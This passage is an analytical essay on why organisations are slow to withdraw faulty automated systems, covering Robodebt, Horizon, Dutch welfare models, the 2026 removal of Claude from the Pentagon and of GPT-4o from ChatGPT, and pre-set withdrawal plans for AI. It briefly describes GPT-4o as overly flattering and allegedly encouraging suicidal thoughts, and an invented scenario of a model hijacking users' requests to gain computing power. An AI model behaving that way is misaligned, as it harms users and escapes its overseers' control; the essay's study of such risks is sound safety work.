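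In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a senior lawyer at the tax authority, reviewed its treatment of about 300 families who had used the same childminding agency. She concluded that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate them. Managers did not follow her advice, and the public did not see her memo until 2020. Palmen wrote about how staff had treated these families, not about the risk model, although the case is sometimes described as officials ignoring a warning about an algorithm. Parents who already faced impossible debts would still have needed help if the authority had fixed the model, which compensation alone would have left unchanged.

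The parts of the system also ended at different times. The tax authority stopped using nationality to score applications in October 2018, according to the Dutch data protection authority. A year later the Council of State, the country's highest court for such disputes, ruled that parents did not always have to repay everything. For years it had upheld the stricter approach, which let officials say the law left them no choice. By then journalists and two members of parliament had made the families' treatment a national issue. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

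### Horizon

Britain's state-owned Post Office runs many of its branches through postmasters, who work under contract and can be liable for missing money. In 1999 it began installing Horizon, an IT system that kept the branches' accounts. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some employees of the supplier, Fujitsu, knew before the launch that Horizon could show losses that had not happened. Postmasters began complaining almost immediately. The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, concluded that the Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

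The Post Office used shortfall figures from Horizon to prosecute people for theft and false accounting, and each conviction made Horizon look more reliable. More than 900 people faced wrongful prosecution over these shortfalls, according to the BBC's *Post Office Horizon IT contract extended for another year*. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence.

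The Post Office stopped bringing these prosecutions in 2013, after a barrister advised that Fujitsu's expert witness had not told courts about known bugs. It still held postmasters liable for shortfalls under their contracts. About 555 claimants sued together, and in 2019 a High Court judge accepted their main arguments. *Post Office scandal* (Lloyd, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the authorities had settled 87% of compensation claims and paid more than £1.7 billion.

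Post Office branches are still using Horizon in December 2026. The Post Office replaced the original version in 2010, but the new one also showed false losses. Another version, also from Fujitsu, followed in 2017. Williams began his inquiry assuming that the 2017 version was much more reliable, but later wrote that this assumption might not be fully justified.

Several attempts to leave Fujitsu or Horizon have failed. The Post Office tried to move Horizon out of Fujitsu's data centres and then went back to them, The Stack reports. It also began building its own replacement, NBIT, which it planned to finish by March 2024 for £200 million. The cost rose to as much as £2 billion, and the Post Office dropped the project, according to Asian Trader's *Post Office renews Fujitsu deal; Scandal's oldest victim slams 'paltry' compensation*. An October 2024 plan called for a replacement in every branch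 by the end of 2028 (PublicTechnology, 2024).

The Post Office has since chosen the consultancy Accenture to take over the existing system, and Accenture and two software firms, OneView Commerce and Escher, to provide the new one. Asian Trader's *Post Office appoints Accenture and OVC to lead Horizon replacement programme* dates the choice of Accenture and OneView to 21 May 2026. The Post Office has agreed to complete the handover from Fujitsu in summer 2027, which will end Fujitsu's contract, but Horizon will stay in use. The Post Office was still working out a timetable for phasing in the new system, according to its summer 2026 press release *All suppliers now in place for Horizon replacement programme*.

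The Post Office's *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (2025), a public notice about paying Fujitsu £41 million to continue until March 2027, explains the delay. Horizon combines five systems, including banking, mail and government services, written in outdated versions of programming languages. No product on the market met all of the Post Office's needs without a lot of extra work, and changing supplier quickly could have interrupted service and caused problems in moving the data. In February 2026 the Post Office also gave Accenture a contract for related back-office systems without competition, partly because the systems contained undocumented tools that it could not safely hand to anyone else.

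These reasons are plausible, but the Post Office had to give reasons of this kind. Procurement law allowed it to extend the contract without competition only if changing supplier was impossible for economic or technical reasons and would cause significant inconvenience or extra cost. The Post Office may also have prepared poorly for leaving. In a July 2024 letter, Dan Walton, who managed the Post Office account at Fujitsu, complained that the Post Office was concentrating on an extension and had yet to appoint anyone to manage the exit. Fujitsu had its own reputation to protect, so his letter isn't neutral evidence either.

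The law may also have made delay easier by limiting each extension separately, to half the value of the original contract, which was about £847 million. The £41 million extension was under 5% of that, but the contract's total value had by then reached almost £2.5 billion. Each short extension can look reasonable even when the whole series does not, and the insurer that compared costs one year at a time had the same difficulty.

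The Post Office is probably right to keep Horizon running for now, since closing it without a replacement would stop about 11,500 branches from serving customers. That does not excuse the earlier prosecutions. The Post Office could have kept using the software while refusing to accuse anyone based on its figures alone, which would have prevented the worst harm with little disruption.

### Amsterdam and Rotterdam

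Amsterdam built Smart Check to help decide which applications for social assistance needed closer investigation. The city wanted to avoid another childcare benefits scandal, according to an account in the newspaper Trouw, republished by the Pulitzer Center. The model used 15 pieces of information about each application, and a staff member then checked the ones it flagged.

The city tried Smart Check on real applications from April to August 2023. Its goals for the pilot included wrongly flagging fewer people and reducing bias. According to the city's project summary on openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to do better than the old method and to flag fewer people wrongly, but the evaluators could not determine whether it discriminated. MIT Technology Review reported that the designers had corrected an earlier bias against migrants, but that the model then wrongly flagged Dutch citizens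 and women more often during the pilot. The city abandoned Smart Check in late 2023.

The two accounts may differ partly because a short pilot produces little data. Suppose a model examines 60 honest applicants from each of two groups and wrongly flags 12 (20%) in one and 18 (30%) in the other. That gap would matter a great deal if it persisted. But if the model treated both groups alike, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in five. Amsterdam stopped its pilot without proof of discrimination, whereas a city that required such proof would have kept a model like this running.

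Paul de Koning, a consultant who managed the Smart Check pilot, still believed that promising early results had vindicated the approach, according to a story republished by the Pulitzer Center. But the city's politicians made the final decision, and they had put less of their own work into the model. Stopping was also easy, because staff could go back to choosing applications as they had before.

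Rotterdam stopped later, after using a model for several years to choose which welfare recipients to investigate. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city said it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021, after its audit office criticised the risk of biased results. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes write in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that the city discontinued it in 2023, after a Lighthouse investigation exposed its biases. The auditors seem to have prompted the first stop, though the journalists may have made the model's return impossible.

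### What stopping depended on

| System | Is it AI? | First good evidence of a fault | What ended, and when | Delay | Who forced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | No | November 2014, legal advice | Debts from averaging alone, November 2019 | 5 years | A claimant's court case |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Partly | March 2017, a lawyer's memo | Automatic full repayment, October 2019 | 2½ years | A court, after pressure from press and parliament |
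| Horizon | No | Before the 1999 launch, Fujitsu staff | Post Office prosecutions, 2013 | 14 years | A barrister's advice |
| Horizon | No | Before the 1999 launch, Fujitsu staff | Nothing yet, the software is still in use | Over 27 years | Nobody yet |
| Rotterdam's model | Yes | 2021, an outside audit | Use of the model, 2021 | Months | The audit office |
| Smart Check | Yes | 2023, the pilot | The pilot model, 2023 | Months | The city itself |

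The length of these delays depends heavily on which warning we count from. Robodebt took five years to stop if we count from the advice to Social Services, three from the public criticism of late 2016, and eight months from the government solicitor's advice of March 2019. Rotterdam's delay looks short partly because the city never tested for bias, so there is no early internal finding to count from.

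Smart Check was easy to stop because it was still a pilot and the old method still worked. Australia's Robodebt scheme went ahead even though the legal warning came before it began. Stopping it then would have meant giving up little except the hoped-for savings. But the advice did not reach the department building the scheme, and nobody had made the launch conditional on a favourable legal opinion.

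Systems with visible victims were not always stopped quickly either. Postmasters had been complaining for more than a decade before the prosecutions ended, and Robodebt continued for three years after it became a national controversy. A false shortfall looked like theft by a postmaster, and a false debt looked like a claimant hiding income, so someone who believed the system would see more convictions or debts as a sign that it was working. This could also happen with an AI model that looks for fraud or cheating, because the people it wrongly accuses are the ones whose complaints carry the least weight.

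Outside reviewers helped when they could see the evidence and somebody acted on their findings. Rotterdam's auditors seem to have stopped a model that had not caused a public scandal in the city. Australia's ombudsman reviewed Robodebt in 2017 and recommended improvements but left income averaging in place, and the royal commission later found that officials had misled the ombudsman's office. The Dutch ombudsman criticised the treatment of families who received childcare benefits, also in 2017, two years before the repayment rule changed.

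Courts ended Robodebt and established the truth about Horizon, but only after people with little money had found lawyers and persisted. A government can also avoid a ruling by settling cases one at a time, as Australia did with Masterton's. In Britain and the Netherlands, judges had earlier made things worse by accepting the authorities' figures or rules.

Amsterdam required evidence that Smart Check was good enough, so an unclear result counted against it. In the three scandals, the burden of proof fell on the people affected: postmasters had to explain losses they could not investigate, welfare claimants had to find old payslips, and Dutch parents had to document every payment. Smart Check was also at an early stage, and five cases are too few to tell which difference mattered more. Both Dutch cities acted after the childcare scandal had begun, so neither shows how a city would behave without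 such a disaster nearby.

### Which explanation fits

Some of the record looks like escalation of commitment. The lawyers at Social Services asked for a justification of averaging instead of asking whether it was lawful, and they seem to have started from the decision they wanted to defend. The Post Office's long insistence that Horizon was accurate looks similar.

If personal attachment to an earlier choice were the main cause, newcomers should have found it easier to stop, but Robodebt ran under four human services ministers, and the Post Office had several chief executives between 1999 and 2019. This evidence is limited because the ministers all belonged to the same governing coalition, and the official who headed Human Services at the launch went on to run Social Services in 2017. Still, the scheme ended under the party that started it, and the royal commission began only after that party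 lost power, which fits what Lewis found about political opponents and government agencies.

Incentives explain more of the three scandals. Anybody who stopped Robodebt would have had to admit that the government had taken money unlawfully and find hundreds of millions of dollars to repay. Admitting that Horizon produced false figures would have put past convictions in doubt. The longer each system ran, the more there was to admit, so the personal consequences of stopping it grew worse, even where the software would have been easy to do without. The rule for withdrawal does not count these consequences, since the money was already owed, but the people making the decision could not ignore them and could often avoid blame by waiting.

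The Post Office's dependence on Horizon explains why the system is still in use, but not why the Post Office prosecuted people on evidence from it. Dependence explains little about Robodebt, because the department could stop raising debts based on averaged income as soon as the government decided to. Officials in the Dutch childcare case could also have softened the repayment rule without replacing any software, though they argued that the courts had approved the rule.

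The record often doesn't show whether a decision came from misjudgement or incentives. When the department dropped Masterton's debt, its officials may have believed that averaging was lawful and her case was an awkward exception, or they may have expected to lose. Either belief would have led to the same decision. Williams found that senior Post Office employees "knew or, at the very least, should have known" that Horizon could make errors. Someone who knew and said nothing was probably protecting the organisation or a career, while someone who should have known may have sincerely misjudged the evidence. Williams's detailed account of who knew what was not ready in July 2026, when he wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (Williams, 2026) that the remaining five volumes were some months from completion.

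### The systems that never became scandals

Public inquiries, like the auditors' reports on old computer systems, leave out the systems that officials stopped without trouble, so the three scandals can't show how often officials ignore good warnings. If officials had dropped Robodebt before its launch because of the November 2014 advice, hardly anyone would remember the proposal.

Inquiries also search the files for warnings that turned out to be right. But a large department receives many warnings, and some are wrong. Suppose its lawyers object to 40 schemes, and 30 of them are lawful. An official who has seen many mistaken objections may have reason to doubt the next one, and an inquiry into a single disaster will not reveal that reason. This is a weak defence for Robodebt, where officials could have asked for a definitive legal opinion at any time, but it is stronger when the warning is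 based on an unclear test of an AI model.

A public register could correct both problems if it covered every automated system that helps to decide about people's money or rights, starting with the pilot. The Netherlands already has a national register of algorithms. The City of Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check describes the model's purpose, its 15 pieces of data and the bias tests before the pilot, and promises a decision once the pilot is over. To show whether warnings work, a register would also need to record:

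- the date of each serious warning, who raised it and who received it
- the decision that followed, the reasons for it, and the name of the person responsible
- any restriction, suspension or replacement, and whether the system later returned
- what later evidence showed about the warning, including when it was mistaken

Entries would have to stay public after a system closed, or systems that were successfully stopped early would again be missing from the public record. Departments should also register each request for legal advice or testing on the day they make it. If they had to register only final documents, they could keep an unwelcome answer out of the register by leaving it as a draft, as Social Services did in 2018.

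## How hard it was to remove two AI models in 2026

In 2026 the US military stopped using Anthropic's model Claude, and OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Neither organisation had nearly as much to admit as the government that stopped Robodebt, which had taken money unlawfully. Both models still worked for most of their users, and neither was removed after the discovery of a dangerous new fault. The two cases are therefore weak evidence of whether organisations act on warnings, but good evidence of how much work and resistance to expect when removing a popular model. Similar models took over in both cases, and removal without a replacement would probably have been harder.

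### Why the Pentagon gave up Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military use and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, partly because it thought Claude was not reliable enough for such work, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

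On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the military six months to phase them out. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk. According to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, 2026), Anthropic's refusal to permit the two uses prompted these actions.

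Another reason the Pentagon removed Claude was that it worried about relying so much on a model it might lose access to. Until recently, Claude was the only AI model it had authorised for classified work. In January, after American forces captured Venezuela's leader Nicolás Maduro, Anthropic asked the software company Palantir whether Claude had been used in the raid. Anthropic called the question routine, but Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, took it as a sign that the military could lose access. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) describes a podcast interview in which Michael said he had imagined the software failing or refusing a request in the middle of the next operation.

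In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model. Judge Rita Lin struck down one of the two designations in August. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

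### What the military had to rebuild

Replacing the model was the easy part of removing Claude. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models" (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*). Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, explained that Claude sat on top of existing software and mostly worked like a chatbot. It summarised information and could not launch a weapon.

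The model was hard to remove because of everything people had built around it. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses to analyse intelligence and choose targets, included prompts and automated workflows made with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One source told Air Force Times that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven for another model. Developers risked losing the agents they had created to search large amounts of data. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement system for military networks could take 12 to 18 months.

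People also had to learn how the new models fail. Someone who has used Claude for months knows which of its answers need a second look. Kahn worried that staff would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. A hurried switch can therefore, for a while, reduce or even reverse the safety benefit of removing a model. This would matter most in targeting, where there may be little time to check an answer.

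Many contractors also didn't know where they were using Claude. Software companies buy and build on one another's products, so a customer may not be able to tell that an application depends on Anthropic. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, pointed out that contractors might also find it hard to show that their software contained no open-source code from Anthropic. These are the hidden dependencies that Sculley and colleagues described, but spread across thousands of companies instead of one.

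### A deadline that moved

The military kept using Claude in its war with Iran, where AI helped identify potential targets. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said on 17 March that it would take more than a month even to start moving those operations to other models. Losing the model during a war would have made *B*, the benefit lost, unusually large.

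In a memo of 6 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, had already said that units could apply to keep Claude beyond the deadline for critical work with "no viable alternative" if they submitted a plan to reduce the risk. She also told officials to prioritise removing Claude from systems that support nuclear weapons and missile defence (Alper, 2026, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*).

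Davies also set a new deadline, and four weeks later she set another. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) describes the changes.

| Order | Time allowed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's announcement, 27 February | 6 months | 27 August |
| Davies's first memo, 6 March | 180 days | 2 September |
| Davies's second memo, 2 April | 180 days | 29 September |

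Passing the order down took much of this time. The Air Force issued its own version, less than a page long, on 21 May. Its research laboratory notified contractors on 9 July, 98 days into the final 180, although some seem to have heard earlier. The laboratory asked them to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them all by 1 September. A contractor that first heard from this notice had 54 days to finish the removal, while the Pentagon had given itself six months.

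### Staff who waited for a settlement

Some staff delayed on purpose. A Pentagon technologist told Air Force Times that colleagues were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to create workflows. The chief information officer of a federal agency planned to do the same, expecting Anthropic and the government to reach an agreement before the deadline. Others complied because, as one official put it, "no one wants to end their career over this".

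Waiting can be sensible for the people doing the work. Suppose a team needs 100 hours to rebuild its workflows for another model, and believes there is a 40% chance of a settlement that would make the work unnecessary. If the team starts now, it will certainly spend the 100 hours. If it waits, it will spend nothing in the event of a settlement, and otherwise 100 hours plus *r*, the extra hours that rushing adds. Waiting is cheaper on average when

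**0.6 × (100 + r) < 100, which means r < 67**

The team should therefore wait unless rushing would add at least two thirds to the work. This calculation covers only the team's time, not any harm the model might do in the meantime, which would be the main consideration if someone had ordered the removal for safety reasons.

It was reasonable to hope for a settlement. The Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic after announcing the ban, and at one point wrote that "we are very close here". On 2 September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic was "back on the right side". *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reports that Michael publicly corrected him the next day. Judge Lin's August ruling gave people another reason to wait, because a court might have told the Pentagon to undo work that contractors were rushing to finish.

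The delays are hard to attribute to a single cause. Staff described Claude as better than the alternatives, which could be an accurate judgement, a preference for the tool they knew, or both. One contractor complained that xAI's model Grok gave inconsistent answers to the same question. But some people planned their delay around a settlement, which suggests they were comparing the drawbacks of switching and waiting, and weren't merely attached to the tool they had.

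### When Claude was gone

On 10 September Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the move was complete, that the rest would follow by the end of the month, and that Palantir's work, including Maven, had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But people who spoke to the BBC said Claude was still in Maven in late September. The Pentagon said that its use of Claude had ended by about 5 October.

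Both accounts of Maven could be partly right. Michael may have meant that Maven's main functions had moved to other models, while the BBC's sources may have been describing older workflows that still called on Claude. "Transitioned" could also mean that a replacement was available while some people still used Claude. But Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had a reason to describe the move as a success, and anonymous sources can have motives too. If the Pentagon published an access log, it would show whether Maven was still using Claude.

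The 90% figure is also hard to interpret, because Michael did not say what he was counting. A department that moves the 90 simplest of its 100 systems has moved 90% of its systems but perhaps only half of its work. Organisations tend to leave the hardest systems until last, as the US agencies with decades-old computers did.

By the Pentagon's dates, the removal took about seven months from the designation and ended 39 days after Hegseth's original deadline. Seven months is much less than the 12 to 18 months Saunders estimated for certification. He may have been too pessimistic, or the Pentagon may have hurried its checks. The Pentagon also had a head start, because OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting.

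At a conference in March, Michael predicted "minimal" disruption because the workflows for different models were very similar, according to MeriTalk's *DOD CTO Predicts Minimal Disruption in Anthropic Exit*. In September he said the change had "been great". He reported that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. If he is right, some of the spring's resistance came from habit, or OpenAI's models improved enough over the summer to change people's minds.

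Another official was less content, telling Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could achieve what took four hours on government systems. This isn't a fair comparison of the models, because the official was using GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for unclassified work, which did not let staff build agents or connect a model to their email. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that two of the portal's three models arrived on 31 August, so many staff had only just received them. Still, the remark suggests that an organisation can replace a model on schedule and take much longer to replace everything people did with it.

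While the military was removing Claude, it was becoming more dependent on Maven. The Pentagon's AI chief said in September that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). The Pentagon could change the model inside Maven because Maven itself kept running. If the Pentagon ever had to remove Maven, some of the systems it replaced might no longer exist.

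### GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT twice

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. Users protested, many of them under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back for paying customers. OpenAI (2026) said some subscribers had wanted more time to switch models for tasks such as developing creative ideas, and had preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

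Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised plenty of notice if the company ever retired GPT-4o again. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice, and on 13 February it removed the model from ChatGPT. The company said that its newer models now had more personality and let people choose how warm or enthusiastic ChatGPT should be, and that only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day.

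That figure may understate how popular GPT-4o was. Most people stay with whichever model an app offers first, and OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying users. If one user in 20 paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose the model. In absolute terms, 0.1% of every 100 million users is 100,000 people. Still, even 2% is a small minority, and OpenAI could reasonably decide to stop maintaining a separate model for them.

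OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT but said in its January announcement that the API would remain unchanged "at this time", so companies could keep using the model in their own products. The exception was chatgpt-4o-latest, a version that tracked the one in ChatGPT. OpenAI told developers in November 2025 that it would close this version, and shut it down in mid-February. Users who missed GPT-4o could therefore still reach a form of it through another company's app or with a little programming.

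### What people said GPT-4o did to them

Some people thought the warmth that users wanted to keep was dangerous. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model too flattering and agreeable. In August, about two weeks after OpenAI restored the model, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company. They alleged that GPT-4o had encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, with claims that the model had contributed to suicides and delusions. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Raine's death.

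Lawsuits can reveal a possible harm, but they can't show how common it is or whether another model would have done better. Among hundreds of millions of users, some will be in crisis whatever software they use, and lonely or distressed people may be especially likely to confide in a chatbot. To separate the model's effect from these factors, researchers would need to compare GPT-4o users with similar people who used another model, much as the second Vioxx trial compared the drug with a placebo. Only OpenAI has the conversations such a study would need.

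OpenAI did not mention the lawsuits or any danger to users when it announced the retirement. It may have had them in mind, but it presented the retirement as an ordinary replacement of an old model. If safety had been the reason, OpenAI would have needed to explain why it left the model in the API, where other companies could keep offering it to the same kinds of people.

### Why users fought for it

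The best-known study of the protest is Huiqian Lai's *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), which analysed 1,482 social media posts. Lai coded them for two kinds of investment in GPT-4o. Some people relied on the model as a work tool, while others were attached to it as a companion. Lai also found that people who felt OpenAI had taken away their choice were important in turning private complaints into a public campaign about users' rights.

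Dependence and attachment call for different remedies. People who rely on GPT-4o for writing or coding need time and help to adapt to another model, as Palantir's engineers did, but those who think of it as a friend may not accept even a better replacement. Running the old and new models side by side for a few months would at least keep both groups from feeling that they had no say.

Lai studied people who cared enough to post, and one person can write many posts, so we can't use the results to estimate what share of GPT-4o's users felt either way. The posts also show only what people said they felt during the protest, when exaggeration might help the cause. Someone who wrote in August that they couldn't work without GPT-4o may have been working happily with GPT-5 by October. A survey that followed a random sample of users for several months would be better evidence of how deep the attachment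 went.

The protest is also weak evidence of whether removing the model was right. If GPT-4o harmed some people by agreeing with them too readily, they might have been among its keenest defenders, because they enjoyed the agreement that was hurting them. But it would be wrong to assume this of any particular protester. OpenAI accepted that many had ordinary reasons for objecting, such as creative work that the new model did less well.

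### How the removals bear on the four views

| | Claude in the US military | GPT-4o in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The customer | The developer |
| Main reason given | Anthropic's limits on use | Few users, better successors |
| First announced | 27 February 2026 | 7 August 2025 |
| Ended | About 5 October 2026 | 13 February 2026 |
| What slowed it down | Rebuilding, approvals, hope of a settlement | Protests by users |
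| What took over | Models from OpenAI, xAI and Google | Newer OpenAI models |
| Where the model remained | With Anthropic's other customers | In the API |

Sceptics who doubt that deployed AI systems are hard to remove can point to the outcomes. The US military had described Claude as deeply embedded and used it in a war, but still replaced it in about seven months. Users forced OpenAI to reverse its decision to remove a model, but the model left ChatGPT about six months later. Since even such a popular model could be removed, many claims that an ordinary company "can't" change its AI supplier deserve some doubt.

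However, the military had advantages that an ordinary company lacks. Its leaders could order staff and contractors to comply, money was not the main obstacle, and three rival developers were eager to take over. The Pentagon has given no total for the cost of rebuilding, approvals and lost output. A determined government could afford the switch, but it may still have cost more than it was worth.

Both cases support a limited form of the dependence view, since dependence slowed the removals but did not prevent them. Claude's users had to rebuild workflows, and some of GPT-4o's users had fitted the model into their jobs. Dependence might have been a bigger obstacle for less determined decision makers, because anyone looking for a reason to abandon the removals would have found plenty.

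Pentagon officials were determined to remove Claude because they had incentives to do so. Trump and Hegseth had publicly attacked Anthropic, so keeping Claude would have embarrassed them, and lower-ranking officials risked their careers by resisting. Usually, the person who stops a system is held responsible for the disruption and gets no credit, which is one reason not to expect the same effort when the only argument for removal is a worrying test result.

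OpenAI's reversal in August looks more like the case of the farmers and taxpayers, because the company gave the organised group, its paying customers, what they wanted. By February that group was smaller, and OpenAI had less income to lose by disappointing it.

The psychological view fits the protest, since GPT-4o users experienced its replacement as a loss even though OpenAI offered them a newer model. But many of them may simply have liked GPT-4o better, in which case they really did lose something. Researchers could test these explanations by asking people who had never used either model to try both without knowing which was which. If these newcomers preferred GPT-5 while existing users still chose GPT-4o, familiarity would be the more likely explanation.

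OpenAI's two removal attempts are also inconclusive, because they differed in several ways. The first came without warning and failed within days. OpenAI gave two weeks' notice of the second, after it had made its newer models warmer and most people had already switched. Any of these differences could explain why the second attempt succeeded.

### If there had been no substitute

The Pentagon would have found it much harder to remove Claude if every leading model had shared the same fault. Suppose an intelligence unit can summarise 100 reports a day with Claude, 90 with a rival model and 15 by hand. Switching to the rival would reduce its output by 10 reports a day, while giving up AI altogether would reduce it by 85. A smooth change from one model to another therefore shows how much work is lost by replacing Claude, but almost nothing about how much would be lost without AI.

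A few people in the Pentagon did have to work without AI. One official told Air Force Times that staff were using Microsoft Excel to do some of Claude's former tasks by hand, such as searching large sets of data. If the Pentagon had recorded how long those tasks took and what analysts missed, it would have a rough estimate of *B* for a real withdrawal. A list of the exemptions under Davies's March memo could be just as informative. Each application had to identify critical work for which there was no alternative, so the list would show roughly what the military could not do without a language model.

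Michael instead concluded from the dispute that the Pentagon should never again rely on one supplier. "I need redundancy," he said in March. Having several approved models makes it easier to remove any one of them, which would help if one developer's model proved dangerous. But it does not help with a danger they all share, such as a weakness that lets attackers hijack their instructions. It may even make that problem worse, because staff who can always turn to another model have less reason to practise working without any model.

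Similarly, GPT-4o users who wanted a tool could move to a newer model, and those who wanted a companion could look for another chatbot that suited them. If a developer or regulator decided that all warm, agreeable chatbots were harmful, it would have to remove the replacements too. Far more people would then stand to lose something they valued, and OpenAI could not win them over by making the next model friendlier.

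## Whether rules set in advance can replace a visible failure

A visible accident reveals a risk, forces somebody to decide whether to keep the system, and makes keeping it harder to defend than stopping it. An organisation can try to force that decision without an accident. Before it deploys an AI system, it can settle what evidence will lead to withdrawal, who will order it, and what will do the system's work afterwards.

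Suppose the insurer had written a rule like this before launching its claims model. Each month, outside experts re-examine 500 refused claims. If they find 18 or more wrongful refusals, the chief risk officer suspends the model that day and a reserve of trained handlers takes over. When the company writes the rule, nobody yet has savings from the model to lose or a decision to launch it to defend.

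The rule also changes who takes the blame. The executive who was held responsible for the whole cost of withdrawing the system, but only a quarter of the cost of any accident, could point to the rule. If that cut the executive's share of the withdrawal cost below half, withdrawing would become the safer choice for them. An executive who ignored the rule would leave a record that lawyers could use after an accident.

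But a rule can't replace the trained claims handlers. If the insurer has let them go, the officer will still have to choose between running a risky model and leaving claims unpaid.

### A plan for restricting a model in use

O'Brien and colleagues set out a four-stage plan for AI developers, adapted from how companies respond to cyberattacks. The stages are preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery.

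The developer does most of the work in advance, listing the ways its model could cause a catastrophe and setting a threshold for each. In an example about biological weapons, the threshold is clear evidence that somebody is using the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. Once that threshold is crossed, the developer holds an emergency meeting, then limits the model to customers whose safety depends on it and moves everyone else to an older model. The developer also agrees fallbacks with those customers beforehand, such as an earlier model, ordinary software or human operators, and reserves the right in its contracts to restrict access.

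The developer monitors the model for as long as it is in use. It repeats its tests, checks prompts and outputs for signs of misuse, and collects reports from users, journalists and outside researchers. Staff then separate real incidents from false alarms and harmless events such as planned security tests.

A real incident starts the execution stage, in which the developer alerts the authorities, judges the severity, contains the damage and looks for the cause. Closing one user's account may be enough, but not if that user has already circulated a pathogen design. In the recovery stage, the developer decides whether to bring the model back. O'Brien and colleagues want the bar to be extremely high for relaunching a model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe, and they want the developer to review why the original plan missed the problem.

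They leave each developer to decide who may order a restriction, but describe several arrangements. A filter against pathogen designs has to work automatically, because a human would be too slow. On Toyota's production line, any worker can pull a cord to stop work. When a participant in a vaccine trial falls ill, either the company or an independent safety board can pause the trial, and regulators review the board's advice before the trial restarts.

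An invented scenario shows why companies need to settle early who may shut a model down. A model starts hijacking other users' requests at night to gain computing power. An automatic limit on unsatisfactory answers cuts off most customers, but the hijacking continues. The chief executive is asleep, so the head of the security team shuts the model down under a plan that already allows it.

Such plans can still fail. AI risks have few precedents, so the list of thresholds will have gaps. A popular model produces more data than staff can read, and patient attackers can space out their activity to avoid setting off an alarm. Some failures happen before anyone can meet to discuss them. In 2012 a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. A developer that has guaranteed customers a minimum level of service may also rush a dangerous model back into use, so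 O'Brien and colleagues recommend writing exceptions into those guarantees. To reduce the financial penalty for acting alone, they suggest that developers pool some of the losses from forced withdrawals, as shipowners do with large accidents.

Parts of the plan have since become common. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares the published policies of twelve companies, which include thresholds for dangerous abilities. OpenAI also describes a pause that followed much the same stages. During limited internal use of a new model, staff saw unwanted behaviour that earlier tests had missed. They paused access, wrote new tests based on it, strengthened the safeguards and restored access. OpenAI was responding to a warning rather than a public disaster, but no paying customer lost a product.

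### What developers promise about models already in use

A company can stick to a threshold for release, as OpenAI did when it decided against launching GPT-6.1 Astra. But the promises that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind make about models already in use are much weaker.

Anthropic used to have an explicit rule for when to stop. The first version of its safety policy, from 2023, committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis. In version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic said that if a model already on sale needed stronger safeguards and no interim measure was good enough, it would "de-deploy" the model and replace it with one that lacked the dangerous ability. Anthropic expected to need this step rarely, if ever. It also promised to hold exercises for emergencies, including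 those that required it to restrict access to a deployed model.

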